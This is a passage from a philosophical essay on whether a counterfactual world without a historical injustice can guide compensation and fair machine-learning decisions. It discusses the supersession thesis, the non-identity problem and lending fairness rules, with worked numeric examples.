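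The paper explains how people keep such claims manageable. A wrongdoer is liable only for losses that were reasonably foreseeable and are not the responsibility of someone else, including the victim. The imagined world must also be credible, so it contains no freak accidents or further wrongs. If the owner had left luggage in the car, the vandal might have to pay for damage to the luggage. But if she had been rushing her sick son to hospital, the vandal would not be liable for the effect of the delay on his health, because that effect was not reasonably foreseeable.

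These limits make it easier to assess damages, but not to describe a corrected world. The son would still have been healthier if nobody had broken the window, whether or not the vandal has to pay for the harm to his health. A developer describing that world would have to include his better health. *Uncertain Justice* accepts that its method does not address what today's world would be like without slavery. The method is for deciding the much narrower question of whether a particular loss falls within someone's liability.

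An assessor can also judge some losses without constructing a long alternative history. In another of the paper's examples, a seller writes "functional" on the box of a broken bicycle. The buyer has a claim because the bicycle falls below the standard she was promised, and it makes little difference whether the seller wrote the word six months or sixty years before she bought it. Similarly, if slavery has left people today below some standard they are entitled to, an assessor could compare them with that standard. The assessor would have to defend the standard, but would not have to guess what several generations would have done with their money.

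### Is there anything to estimate?

Even a historian with perfect records might be unable to say what the family would have done, for the same reason that nobody can say how an untossed coin would have landed. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, because the coin lands heads in some of the most similar worlds where it is tossed and tails in others. Stalnaker thinks that one of the two statements is true, but that nothing determines which.

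The coin still had a definite chance of landing heads. If free choices are similar, there may be a fact about how likely the family was to keep the land, even if there is none about whether they would have kept it. That is enough to calculate an expected value, but not to say what this particular family would own today.

Many choices are also more predictable than a coin toss. In *Historical Rights and Fair Shares*, first published in 1995, Simmons (2012) offers a limited defence of theories that base property rights on history. He argues that Native American tribes would not have sold or given away the land they needed to survive as tribes if nobody had deceived or attacked them. He bases this on the tribes' earlier choices and the strength of their cultures, and assumes that other conditions would have stayed much the same.

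This is a good answer to the claim that every unmade choice is a mystery. But it works best for choices that nearly everyone in a group would have made the same way, and over a fairly short period. It would not help much in working out whether one family would have sold a spare field in 1930, or how their children would have invested the money.

A structural causal model gives an answer in every case, because it treats the unmade choice as a variable that already has a value. Let L be 1 if the government leaves the land alone and 0 if it seizes it. Let K be 1 if the family would keep the land when free to do so, and 0 otherwise. Whether they have the land today is then

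H = L × K

The government seized the land, so L = 0 and H = 0 whatever the value of K. The family's lack of land is therefore no evidence about K. If the modeller started with a 60 per cent chance that K = 1, it stays at 60 per cent. Evidence about how the family handled other property might change that figure, but it could not show that K had a value at all, which the modeller assumed by including K.

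### Does a predicted choice count?

Even if there is a fact about what the family would have done, and someone knows it, Waldron doubts that this would settle who owns what. On Nozick's theory, property changes hands justly when its owners actually agree to transfer it. Pomona College's notes on Waldron give the example of someone who would have paid for a serenade had they known how soothing the singer's voice was. That person does not owe money for a performance they never ordered.

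One way to fill the gap is to assume that people would have made economically rational choices. This makes the estimate easier, but it replaces what owners would have chosen with what they had good reason to choose. A theory that rests on people's freedom to do as they like with their property can't easily justify that.

A defender of compensation can reply that a prediction may measure a loss without transferring anything. The assessor in the broken window case treats the unmade drive to the airport as evidence of how much the vandal cost the owner, not as a contract. This reply seems right, and it answers Waldron's objection fairly well when the remedy is money.

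It doesn't explain how a prediction could give someone title to a particular piece of land, but a defender of historical rights may not need that explanation. Simmons's ideal is a return to the situation before the wrong, with no losses for anyone but the wrongdoer. He looks to what would have happened because that ideal is usually impossible. If the land is still there, the family could say it remains theirs until they agree to part with it. The fact that they never chose to sell would then support their claim.

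Predicted choices also raise a problem of fairness for an AI developer. Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant's great-grandfather would have gambled the family's land away, and so assigns the applicant lower corrected savings. The bank would be penalising the applicant for a bet that nobody placed. Crediting another applicant with a clever investment that nobody made would be just as strange.

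### Effects that spread to everyone

An injustice also affects people who are neither its victims nor its perpetrators. Suppose the government seized 20 farms in 1900 and sold them cheaply, which lowered the price of a farm in the district from 100 to 80. A widow who sold her farm that year received 20 less than she otherwise would have, and her buyer saved 20. Banks would have lent less to anyone who used a farm as security. Waldron's point, as summarised in Pomona College's notes, is that everyone's property is tainted, not just that of the people directly involved. If titles depend entirely on history, one old theft could leave almost nobody with a clean title.

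The methods for producing FiND data leave the reference group's records unchanged, so they assume that effects do not spread this way. But if the widow and her buyer both belong to the reference group, their savings would also have been different without the seizure. Statisticians use *no interference* to mean that what happens to one person does not affect another's outcome. This assumption is reasonable in many drug trials, but hard to defend for land, wages or house prices.

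Bennett (2026), in *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice*, discusses a similar worry from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. She thought that we usually cannot trace a direct causal line from particular past actions to the disadvantages of particular people. She therefore based responsibility on people's connections to present injustice instead.

Others accept a rough answer. One of the students at Pomona College argued that a transfer of money between two large populations can't be very precise, but that reparations could still acknowledge a great injustice. That is sensible for a national programme, but a bank that uses a corrected world to decide individual loan applications needs more precision, because an error of 10 could change the decision.

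### Earnings from work that nobody did

Even if everyone agreed on what a person would have had without the injustice, that person might not be entitled to all of it now. The philosopher George Sher argued in 1981 that what people would be entitled to in a world without the injustice carries over only partly to the actual world, because they would have earned some of it through their later actions there.

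Suppose a law school rejects a student because of her race. She would have become a lawyer earning 100,000 a year, but she becomes a teacher and earns 60,000. The school owes her something, but probably not the full 40,000 a year for the rest of her career, since the higher salary would have paid for legal work she never did. She might also have been able to apply to another school the following year. On Sher's account, a claim weakens if the person's own omissions in the actual world contributed to the loss.

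Over several generations, more of what a family would have had comes to depend on such later actions. If the family had kept their land in 1900, their grandchildren might have built a hotel there, and most of the property's value today would come from it. The descendants have a better claim to the value of the land than to the profits of a hotel they never built or ran. Simmons replies that claims are very likely to shrink over time for this reason, but that the passing of time does not itself reduce them. A claim to land that sat untouched for a century would be stronger than a claim to land on which people would have spent ten years building.

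In the loan example, changing the applicant's group adds 20 to their savings. Some of that 20 might be an inheritance, and some might be wages the applicant would have had to earn by working in a better job. The calculation counts both the same way, so it could be right about what the applicant would have had and still overstate what anyone owes them.

### Should it matter how victims responded?

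In 2024, the political theorist David Miller asked whether compensation should also depend on how well a wronged group coped with the injustice. Let Rc be the resources the group would have today without the injustice, Ra what it has now, and Rp what it would have if it had responded prudently to it. The usual measure of compensation is Rc − Ra, and the alternative is Rc − Rp.

Suppose Rc is 100, Ra is 60 and Rp is 75. The usual measure gives 40, and the alternative gives 25, because it leaves out the loss that the group could have avoided. The alternative can also help victims. If unusual efforts had raised Ra to 80, the group's claim would be 25 under the alternative but 20 under the usual measure, so its hard work would not reduce its claim below 25.

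The model for this is accident law, where an injured person who neglects treatment may receive less compensation. But courts do not usually reduce damages when the wrongdoer acted deliberately or recklessly, and Miller infers that victims of slavery or genocide should not have their claims reduced either. In many other cases, it would be unreasonable to expect victims to respond prudently. An injustice can destroy a group's ability to act together. After the United States forced the Cherokee out of Georgia in the 1830s, rival factions sent separate delegations to Washington, and successive administrations played them off against each other while withholding payment.

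Miller gives other reasons for caution. Oppression may cause lasting psychological damage that leads to poor decisions. The prudent policy might violate a central religious norm, such as the Islamic ban on lending at interest, or put some members of the group at risk of destitution. He still thinks victims' responses sometimes affect how much they can claim. If a tanker from one country spills oil near another, and the second country makes no effort to contain the spill, its claim may be smaller.

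This conclusion seems right for compensation, but it makes a corrected world harder to use as a standard. A modeller who accepted Miller's alternative measure would have to estimate two histories, one without the injustice and one with both the injustice and a prudent response. The gap of 20 in the savings example doesn't distinguish between them.

### Would the claimants exist?

The discussion so far has assumed that the same people exist in the actual world and the corrected one. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a reason to doubt this. Who is born depends on which egg and sperm meet, so even a small change in when a couple conceive will usually result in a different child.

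Suppose the seizure in 1900 forced the family to move to a city. The owners' son, who was five at the time, met his wife there in 1920, and their great-granddaughter Ana was born in 1985. If the government had left the family alone, the son would probably have married someone else. Even if he had married the same woman, Ana would have been born only if they and every couple between them and Ana had conceived at almost exactly the same moment as they actually did. So Ana would almost certainly never have existed.

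This creates the *non-identity problem*. On the usual account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it:

loss = wellbeing without the event − wellbeing with it

The owners' son was already alive in 1900, so both terms have a value for him. For Ana, the first term has no value, because she would not have existed without the seizure. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say the seizure made her worse off, however poor her family has been.

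The problem also affects people outside the family. The widow who received less for her farm might have moved to a different town and had different grandchildren. Pomona College's notes list this among Waldron's objections, since slavery changed who is alive today. After a century or more, a corrected world might contain hardly anyone who exists in ours.

### Claims that do not depend on Ana's existence

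Few people conclude that Ana's family has no claim. In *Contemporary Rights and Duties of Apology for Historic Injustice*, Butt (2024) groups accounts of how an old injustice can matter now by whether they hold that the original party still exists, that rights and duties pass to descendants, or that later events create new rights and duties.

A tribe or a state can outlive its members. If a tribe existed before an injustice and still exists, it may be worse off than it would have been without the injustice, even though none of its present members would then have been born. But many wronged groups have no institution that links their past and present members. Garner and Godman (2024), in *A troubled inheritance*, give the example of the Sámi, whom the Nordic states displaced and who had no state of their own.

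Another way to link past and present members is through their position in society. Garner and Godman describe Alasia Nuti's idea of "structural descendants", people who would have suffered the original injustice if they had been alive at the time. This reverses the usual counterfactual by placing people who exist today in the past, so it doesn't matter whether they would have been born without the injustice. Garner and Godman object that accounts based on present disadvantage can leave out the original wrong. If an empire wiped out a small Pacific nation and impoverished its trading partners, such an account would cover the partners' poverty but not the genocide.

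The non-identity problem can also arise for groups. If slavery helped to make African Americans a distinct group, then without slavery that group might not have existed to be better off. *Responding to historical injustices* avoids this problem by arguing that claimants need not belong to the same group that suffered the wrong. It discusses indigenous people's claims in Argentina over the Conquest of the Desert, a nineteenth-century military campaign, and defends a form of collective inheritance.

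Individuals can inherit claims too. The government owed the owners compensation in 1900 and never paid. If that debt passed to their heirs, Ana can claim her share just as she could claim any other unpaid debt to the family. She only has to be an heir, so she doesn't have to show that the seizure made her worse off or that she would have existed without it. Her share may be small, because if everyone in the family had three children, the owners would have 81 descendants in the fourth generation.

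It is harder to justify inheriting a duty to pay compensation than inheriting a right to receive it. Butt points out that people do not generally think someone should inherit more debts than assets without agreeing to it. Claims are therefore easier to defend when the wrongdoer is an institution that still exists, such as a government or Georgetown University, which benefited from a sale of enslaved people in 1838.

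A further reply, which Bernard Boxill and George Sher developed, relies on the repeated failure to pay. In Ana's family, it works as follows:

1. In 1900 the government seizes the land and owes compensation to the owners and their son.
2. The son's daughter is born in 1925. If the government had paid him in 1926, she would still have existed and would have grown up in a richer home. Its failure to pay therefore harms her, and gives her a claim of her own.
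3. Her son is born in 1955. The government's failure to compensate her after that date harms him.
4. Ana is born in 1985, and the government's failure to compensate her father harms her.

Each comparison concerns someone already born, so the non-identity problem does not arise. Butt reports that the philosopher Andrew I. Cohen similarly bases some present claims to an apology on later wrongs that descendants experienced directly.

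The argument is ingenious, and I think it succeeds in showing that Ana can have a claim.

Its drawback is that the claim may shrink with each generation. If compensating a parent would have passed half the benefit to a child, an original debt of 100 gives the son's daughter a claim to 50, her son a claim to 25 and Ana a claim to 12.5, before interest.

These comparisons all concern the actual world with a late payment in 1926, 1956 or 1986, not a world in which the seizure never happened. The inherited debt doesn't depend on such a world either, except as needed to value the land in 1900. So Ana's family can have a good claim to compensation even if there is no answer to what Ana would have had without the seizure.

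### The same person in a causal model

Structural causal models do not avoid the non-identity problem, because they rest on the assumption that the person still exists after the change. Suppose the loan applicant was born in 1985 and the unjust law dates from 1900. The calculation keeps the applicant's U at 5 in a society without the law. But U stands for things like this applicant's upbringing, abilities and luck, and without the law the applicant would almost certainly never have been born.

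The model produces a figure for the applicant's savings whether or not the applicant would have existed, and nothing in its equations shows which is the case. A modeller could add a variable for whether the applicant exists, but savings would then be undefined whenever that variable was 0.

A developer could estimate only the distribution of savings in the corrected world, without asking what any individual would have had. That distribution could have an average of 50 even if none of the people in it exist in the actual world, and it might be enough to generate training data. But when a real person applies for a loan, the bank has to decide which figure in the corrected distribution corresponds to that person. Warping and fairadapt match people to figures by rank. If the applicant would not have existed in the corrected world, this pairs them with somebody else. Rank is a reasonable basis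 for the pairing, but it can't show what the applicant would have had.

Lewis's view of possible worlds offers a partial defence. He held that nobody exists in more than one world, and that a statement about what might have happened to someone is about a *counterpart*, a person in another world who resembles them closely enough. On this view, the bank could say that the applicant would have had 55 if a suitable counterpart has 55. But the bank would have to decide which resemblances matter, and after a century without the law, the counterpart might have different parents, a different home and a different job.

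The problem is much less serious for injustices within a person's own lifetime. Hellman's Darnell was already an adult when employers discriminated against him, so he would have existed without that discrimination, and a model can estimate what he would have earned. A bank could do the same for a 40-year-old applicant whose employers have underpaid her since she was 20. But she probably would not have existed if nobody had redlined her city in the 1930s, so an estimate of savings in that world would be about other people.

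## Can changed circumstances cancel the claim to repair?

Even a complete and accurate account of how history would have gone without an injustice might not show who should own what today. Waldron doubted that anyone can know what people would have chosen, and he also argued in 1992 that a holding that began unjustly can become just without anyone giving it back, because what justice requires depends partly on circumstances. He calls this the *supersession thesis*.

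### The waterholes

Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, explains the thesis with a story about groups living on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. Group G keeps others away from its waterhole, which is fair while they have water of their own. Then a drought dries up every waterhole in the east except G's. Although G acquired its waterhole fairly, it is no longer entitled to turn away its thirsty neighbours, group F, and it might have to ration the water so that everyone has enough.

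In another version, F forces its way to G's waterhole out of greed while water is still plentiful, and starts drinking there without letting G use F's own. This is an injustice, and F ought to leave. Then the same drought comes. F now needs G's water as much as it did in the version without the invasion, so it is now entitled to share the waterhole it had been using unjustly.

The invasion may also help to create the need. Suppose F settles beside G's waterhole. Had F stayed at home, it could have moved to another waterhole when its own ran dry, but the walk from the new settlement is too long. Waldron grants that the invaders deserve no help, since they caused their own trouble. But their infant children did nothing wrong, and many of them would die on the way. G must therefore share with the children, at least until they can safely move.

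The argument is hard to reject, because anyone who does must hold that scarcity never affects property rights. Even Nozick, who based property on history, denied that the owner of the last waterhole in a desert may charge whatever he likes.

But the story shows only that supersession is possible. Waldron says that it is not inevitable, and that changed circumstances can also make an old injustice worse. Supersession depends on whether something relevant to justice has changed, not just on the passing of time. Such a change can happen in one dry year or not at all.

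### When the undone history points the wrong way

The stranded children are the hardest case for using a corrected world as the target. Had F never invaded, its members would now be living near another waterhole, and G would have its own to itself. That arrangement would be fair if F's members already lived there, but someone who knew the counterfactual for certain and tried to bring it about now would send the children on a walk that would kill many of them.

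A world without the past injustice can also contain resources that the actual world lacks. Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, imagines a rich group and a poor group, each with three generations. Together they can safely emit 300 units of greenhouse gases, so each generation of each group is entitled to 50. Each needs at least 25 to meet its basic needs. The first generation of the rich group uses 100. If the first generation of the poor group and the second generation of both groups each use their 50, only 50 units remain for the third generation of both groups to share.

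Without the overuse, each group would have had 50. If the poor group now took its full 50, the last generation of the rich group would have nothing, although its members did nothing wrong. Truccone-Borgogno argues that the poor group can lose its right to the full amount. On this account, circumstances supersede a right when its holder loses it through no choice or fault of their own, a new right takes its place, and a change in circumstances explains both the loss and the new right. The poor group might still deserve compensation in some other form.

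Waldron developed the thesis for New Zealand, where his ancestors settled. The Waitangi Tribunal, which the government set up in 1975 to examine Māori grievances, found that the Crown had acted unconscionably when it acquired most of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu tribe. The Crown paid just over £14,750 for 34 million acres, or about a tenth of an old penny per acre, and left the tribe 35,000 acres. Waldron accepts that serious injustices occurred. But the population is now about 20 times what it was in 1840, most people live in cities, and new farming methods have changed what the land can produce. Millions of people of European descent have nowhere else to go. Waldron finds it unbelievable that justice still requires anything like what it required when Europeans first arrived.

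However, the comparison with the waterholes is loose. F's children would die without G's water, whereas New Zealand could return some land, or the income from it, without anyone dying or leaving. Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron shows only that unjust distributions may become just under limited conditions. Patton adds that it is unclear whether the colonisation of Australia meets them.

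### Does the thesis reward delay?

Waldron also thinks a claim to land rests partly on the land's place in someone's life, which can change just as need can. Over generations, settlers become attached to the land they took, while the people they drove out have to build lives elsewhere, so the original claim may weaken. This argument is less comfortable than the one about thirst because the dispossession itself causes the separation, which seems to give thieves a reason to keep what they took.

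Waldron considers this objection in the case of Israeli settlements in the Occupied Territories, which he takes to be unjust. Settlers hope, and their opponents fear, that the settlements will become more legitimate with time. Waldron argues that the settlers are not stranded as F's children are, because every settlement is within a day's walk of Israel, where the settlers have a right to live. But he accepts that if the settlements are not removed, circumstances could one day change enough for justice to support them.

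Waldron replies to the objection that the thesis never excuses an injustice that someone is committing now. People should stop it or, if they fail, reverse it as soon as possible. The prospect of supersession may make this more urgent, since it can add to the victims' despair. But once circumstances really have changed, Waldron refuses to reject the thesis just to deter other wrongdoers. That would deny people what justice now requires, and he compares it to hanging an innocent man to prevent worse crimes.

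This is convincing about F's children, who should not go thirsty to deter others. It is less convincing when the original wrongdoers gain, or when anyone gains more than they need. Still, G could let everyone drink and demand payment for the water F took over the years, which would remove much of the reward for waiting.

### Returning property and repairing a wrong

Harrison (2021) develops such a reply in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*. *Restitution* gives back the very thing that was taken to whoever has a right to it. *Reparation* is what wrongdoers owe to the people they wronged, and it can include money, other help or an apology. If one group burns another's oil, nobody can return the oil, but the group that burned it still owes reparation.

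Changed circumstances can rule out restitution, since G can't have its waterhole to itself while F's children depend on it. Other forms of reparation usually remain possible. For the Māori, Harrison suggests reserved positions in government, special assistance, or public help with buying former Māori land when it comes up for sale. Even if F and G were both so poor that any transfer would threaten F's survival, F could apologise now and compensate G later.

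Harrison concludes that claims to reparation survive changes in circumstance. But in the case of extreme poverty, only the claim to an apology does. G's claims to the waterhole and to an immediate payment both give way because F needs what it would have to give up. The form of repair therefore matters less than what it would take from people who need the resources now.

Harrison also argues that Waldron conflated restitution and reparation. That is a fair criticism of the 1992 article, which Waldron introduced as being about reparation, but by 2004 he treated compensation for F's invasion as a separate question. In a 2022 reply to critics, he went further and argued that circumstances can supersede claims to restitution but not claims to compensation for the wrong itself. Suppose F took water worth 10 a year for 20 years before the drought. After the drought, F does no further wrong by drinking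 there, but it still owes 200 for the earlier years, plus interest.

### Partial, dormant and final supersession

A claim can also lose only part of its force, or lose its force temporarily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore distinguish partial from full supersession, and dormant from final supersession.

*Partial* supersession leaves some of the original claim in place. Suppose G's waterhole gives 100 litres a day after the drought, and G needs 40 litres and F needs 30. If supersession is full, history doesn't affect how they share the water. They might split the spare 30 litres equally, so G gets 55 and F gets 45. If it is partial, F might get only the 30 it needs, while G keeps the other 70.

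*Dormant* supersession suspends a claim until circumstances change again. For example, if rain refills F's old waterhole, F has to go home. Supersession is *final* if the claim can never return, perhaps because both groups have lived around G's waterhole for generations and it would be wrong to expel either.

Waldron accepts that supersession is a matter of degree, but he resists the idea that newcomers must always receive less because of how they arrived. Reibold (2019) defends partial restitution of land in *Why indigenous land rights have not been superseded*. Present holders would keep the rights they need to satisfy their attachments and basic claims to a fair share, and the remaining rights would go back to Indigenous peoples. For example, a farming family might keep its house and fields while a tribe regained control of mining. Drawing on work by Cara Nine, Harrison similarly notes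 that a people could probably regain the power to make laws for a territory without threatening the survival of anyone who lives there.

These distinctions make the thesis much less threatening to historical claims. Applying them also requires information that a model of history without the injustice would not contain, such as how much water each group needs today and whether F could now live somewhere else.

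### Does a claim need an injury?

Reparation, as Harrison defines it, requires an injury, and on the usual account of harm this brings back the comparison with the undone world. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, therefore distinguishes two accounts of when a person has a claim to redress:

- **Wrongful injury:** a person has a claim if and only if they suffer an injury that results from the wrongful act.
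- **Wrongful action:** a person has a claim if and only if the act wronged them.

Lambrecht argues that the wrongful-injury account fails for old injustices. One reason is the non-identity problem, which arose in Ana's case. Another is that so much has happened since the government seized her family's land in 1900 that some other event might have left her just as poor.

Meyer has proposed measuring injury against a fixed standard instead, such as what people need for a minimally good life. This avoids comparing the actual world with one in which the injustice never happened. But Lambrecht objects that many descendants of Jews who fled pogroms for North America now live comfortably, so they would have no claim under this standard.

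An act can wrong someone without making them worse off. In an example from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a man enters a house while the owner is away, sleeps in the bed, and leaves without the owner finding out. The man wronged the owner, even though the owner lost nothing. Lambrecht concludes that claims to redress should rest on the wrong rather than on an injury, because claims based on the wrong can survive both changed circumstances and the non-identity problem.

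This is a promising way to avoid depending on the undone world. But the people whose land the government seized in 1900 are dead, so Ana needs a further basis for her claim, such as inheritance or the government's later failure to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another possibility, *surviving duties*, which continue to bind living people after the person who held the right has died. Many people think, for example, that they should keep a promise to someone who has since died. The seizure may show that the government owes Ana's family something, but Lambrecht's distinction also leaves open how much, which could range from an apology to a large sum of money.

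### Wrongs that have not stopped

In *Against Supersession* (2011), the Cree legal scholar Douglas Sanderson argues that the wrongs against Indigenous peoples are "contemporary and on-going" as well as historical. He accepts that circumstances have changed, but says that people still have to deal with injustice in the present, even if this involves difficult choices and probably sacrifice. The philosopher Esme Murdock similarly objects that talk of supersession confines colonial injustice to a past that nobody can recover.

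Canadian law gives an example of a wrong that lasted long after the original dispossession. Christie explains in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals* that the legal system denied for more than a century that Indigenous communities had substantial property interests in their land. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Aboriginal title, a right to exclusive use and occupation, had existed since the Crown asserted sovereignty. On that view, some communities had been rightful owners all along, while governments and courts refused to recognise their ownership.

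Sanderson's point does not refute the supersession thesis on its own. Waldron claims that keeping the land can stop being unjust, so a critic who calls the dispossession an ongoing wrong has to show that it is still wrong. The critic has a stronger case against a new wrong, such as a government's breach of a treaty this year, which a rise in population since 1840 does not excuse. Sanderson is also right to raise the question of sacrifice, which the waterhole story makes too easy. Most present landholders could give up part of what they have and still keep what they need to live.

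Whether changed circumstances cancel a claim depends on which changes count as morally relevant. Christie, who writes as an Indigenous scholar, argues that writers on supersession settle this without considering Indigenous ideas about how people belong to land or how that connection can end. If a people believes that generations of forced absence do not weaken its connection to a place, it rejects the starting premise of Waldron's argument about fading attachment. Waldron's argument about drought is harder to reject, because few people would deny that thirst is morally relevant.

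### What is left of G's claim

Suppose F's children are drinking from G's waterhole after the drought, and G asks what F still owes. G has lost its right to keep them out, at least for now, and knowing more about how history would have gone without the invasion would not restore that right. G still has a claim to an apology, because that claim depends only on the fact that F invaded.

The claim to 200 for the water depends on how much F took and what it was worth at the time. Assessing it requires comparing the water G had in those years with what G would have had, but not tracing an alternative history to the present. If rain refills F's old waterhole and G asks for exclusive use again, that claim depends on G's original right and F's present needs, not on a prediction of what G would have done with the water.

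G might also ask for the value of the cattle it would have raised and of all their descendants. Only this part of the claim requires estimating a long history that never happened. Even an accurate estimate might overstate what F owes, because G never did the work of raising the herd. F's children also have to live on whatever remains after F has paid.

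## Should decisions in the actual world follow the corrected one?

Suppose a bank has answered, for one customer, the questions that earlier sections described as hard. It knows which unjust law to imagine away, how much poorer the law left her family, and that changed circumstances have not cancelled her claim. It also knows that her risk of defaulting on a loan would have been 10 per cent in the corrected world. Her actual risk is 30 per cent, because she has less money to fall back on. The bank could treat her as it would have in the corrected world, but whether it should do so depends on how the loan would affect her in the actual world.

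### A loan that helps in one world and hurts in the other

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, use a simple formula for the effect of a loan on a borrower. Repaying it improves her position by some amount, defaulting worsens it, and the expected effect weights the two by their probabilities. Suppose that this borrower gains 10 if she repays and loses 25 if she defaults. If p is her risk of default, the loan is worth

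10(1 − p) − 25p

to her. At the 10 per cent risk she would have had in the corrected world, this is 9 − 2.5 = 6.5. At her actual risk of 30 per cent, it is 7 − 7.5 = −0.5. The loan stops being worth having once her risk passes 10/35, or about 29 per cent.

So the law made her family poorer, and an ordinary loan would on average make her slightly poorer still. She might still want it, since −0.5 is close to zero and the formula leaves out what owning a home may mean to her. But the bank can't use the 6.5 to defend the loan, because that is what the loan would be worth to someone with savings she doesn't have.

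### Changing the terms without changing the forecast

A model trained on data corrected by changing some recorded defaults to repayments might estimate her risk of default at 10 per cent. The bank would then lend to her on ordinary terms. It would expect 100 of every 1,000 borrowers like her to default, but 300 would.

A bank that keeps the forecast at 30 per cent can still use the corrected world as a reason to offer her something better. Suppose a public programme pays part of her deposit, so that she borrows less and her monthly payments fall. If this cuts her actual risk to 15 per cent, and the gain and loss stay the same, the loan is worth 8.5 − 3.75 = 4.75 to her. The bank can report both forecasts honestly, because they describe different loans. Another programme might limit her loss on default to 15, which would make the original loan worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. A guarantee that compensates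 only the bank would help her less. The bank might then agree to lend, but she would still lose 25 if she defaulted.

What she would have had without the law can help show that someone owes her a subsidy, and perhaps how large it should be, but it is not evidence about whether she will repay a loan.

Few people would confuse these questions in medicine. Suppose a city let a factory pollute one neighbourhood's water for decades, and a patient who grew up there has damaged kidneys. Her doctor has to prescribe for the kidneys she has, because a drug dose that would be normal for healthy kidneys could poison her. If she needs dialysis, it would be absurd to refuse it on the grounds that she would have been healthy without the pollution. The pollution may still be an excellent reason for the city to pay for her care.

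The consequences of a wrong decision also differ between medicine and lending. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a medical case in which a failed treatment does no harm but an untreated patient gets worse. A treatment with a 30 per cent chance of working would then be worth giving, although a loan with a 70 per cent chance of repayment was not worth taking.

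### The theory of second best

The *theory of second best*, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, gives a general reason why copying part of an ideal can backfire. In a standard model, an economy does as well as it can when several conditions hold together. One is that every firm charges a price equal to its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. According to the encyclopedia article *Theory of Second Best*, if a monopoly breaks this condition by charging more, other firms could still meet the remaining conditions, but doing so is generally no longer best.

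For example, suppose a train trip and a bus trip each cost 4 to provide, and a monopoly charges 6 for the train. If the bus fare is 4, some people who prefer the train will take the bus because it is cheaper, even though this saves no resources. A bus fare somewhat above 4 may then be better, although 4 would be right if the train fare were also 4.

The corrected world likewise combines more savings and lower risk for the borrower with a bank loan on ordinary terms. The bank can't give her the history that would have produced the savings. If it copies only the approval, its decision matches the corrected world, but she is worse off on average.

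People usually apply the theory of second best to policies and assume it matters little for choosing moral principles. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* disputes that assumption. If the paper is right, a principle such as "lend to people as a just society would" needs a separate defence for use in an unjust society.

Closeness to an ideal can still matter under the theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the best state we can reach may still be the one closest to the ideal, provided that we compare states by things that are valuable in themselves and that more of each is always better. A loan is valuable mainly for what it leads to. If the bank therefore compares worlds by how well off the borrower is, refusing the ordinary loan leaves her slightly closer to the corrected world than approving it does, and the loan with a subsidised deposit brings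 her closer still. The corrected world may therefore be a reasonable guide to which outcomes to aim for, even when we should not copy its decisions.

### Closing the wrong gap

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, make the related criticism that most work on fair machine learning is *ideal theory* on a small scale. In political philosophy, ideal theory describes a just society and judges the actual one by its distance from it, while *non-ideal theory* starts with particular injustices and asks what causes them and who should act. In the work they criticize, a developer imagines a fair world, chooses a measure on which the actual world falls short, such as equal approval rates, and adjusts a model until the gap closes.

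The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a political example. Perhaps nobody would need to take race into account in a perfectly just society, but that does not show that race-blind policies would produce such a society. Some people nonetheless conclude that governments should stop taking race into account now, which would rule out policies meant to repair racial injustice.

The clearest example in machine learning is a study of admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. The method had to admit men and women at equal rates without using anyone's sex, so it gave weight to features correlated with sex, such as an applicant's subfield. This helped applicants in human-computer interaction, which more women had chosen, and hurt applicants in machine learning, where men were more common. The method therefore penalised women applying in the fields with the fewest women. It closed the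 overall gap but gave women another reason to avoid those fields.

Measuring a gap also doesn't settle who should close it. If sex affects schooling and schooling affects hiring, a causal model may estimate the total effect of sex on who gets a job. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that this estimate doesn't settle how far the employer is responsible, or what it should do about a disadvantage that began at school. In the loan example, a legislature passed the unjust law, and the bank may have had no part in it. If the bank lends as though the borrower's risk were 10 per cent, extra defaults will harm both the bank and the borrower, although the legislature committed the wrong.

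A model generally can't satisfy several fairness measures at once, as several proofs show. Fazelpour and Lipton take these proofs to mean that one decision-maker that controls only its own predictions can't remove every disparity in an unjust society. They don't think the proofs show that fairness is impossible, as some people conclude. The decision-maker has to choose which disparities to address, and it can't make that choice from a description of the ideal alone.

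Part of this criticism doesn't apply to a target based on history. Fazelpour and Lipton object that demographic parity treats all gaps alike. In American universities, Asian students are better represented than white students despite past discrimination against Asians, and Black students are less well represented because of past discrimination. Both gaps violate parity. A modeller who imagines the world without a particular injustice has to ask how each gap arose, and so could tell the two apart. But the modeller would still have to find out what closing a gap would do to people now.

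### What fairness rules do over time

Liu and colleagues addressed that question for lending. They compared a bank that only maximised profit with banks that also had to follow a fairness rule. One rule, demographic parity, required equal approval rates across groups, and the other required equal approval rates only among those who would repay. They then calculated how one round of lending under each policy would change the disadvantaged group's average credit score.

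A rule meant to help a group can harm it, as the borrower's figures show. Suppose the bank approves members of her group in order of risk, starting with the safest.

| Borrowers | Risk of default | Value to each | Total for the group so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 10% | 6.5 | 130 |
| Next 20 | 30% | −0.5 | 120 |
| Next 20 | 50% | −7.5 | −30 |

If the bank approves only the first 20, the group gains 130. If equal approval rates require 40 loans, the group still gains, but less. At 60 loans, the group ends up worse off than if the bank had lent to nobody.

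Liu and colleagues proved that either fairness rule could lead to improvement, no change or decline. Profit maximisation alone never caused a decline, assuming the bank stops lending before its loans start to hurt borrowers. The fairness rules did better when the bank underestimated how likely the disadvantaged group was to repay, because it was then refusing people a loan would have helped. Liu and colleagues also suggested that, instead of aiming for equal rates, the bank could aim directly to raise the group's average score while keeping a minimum profit.

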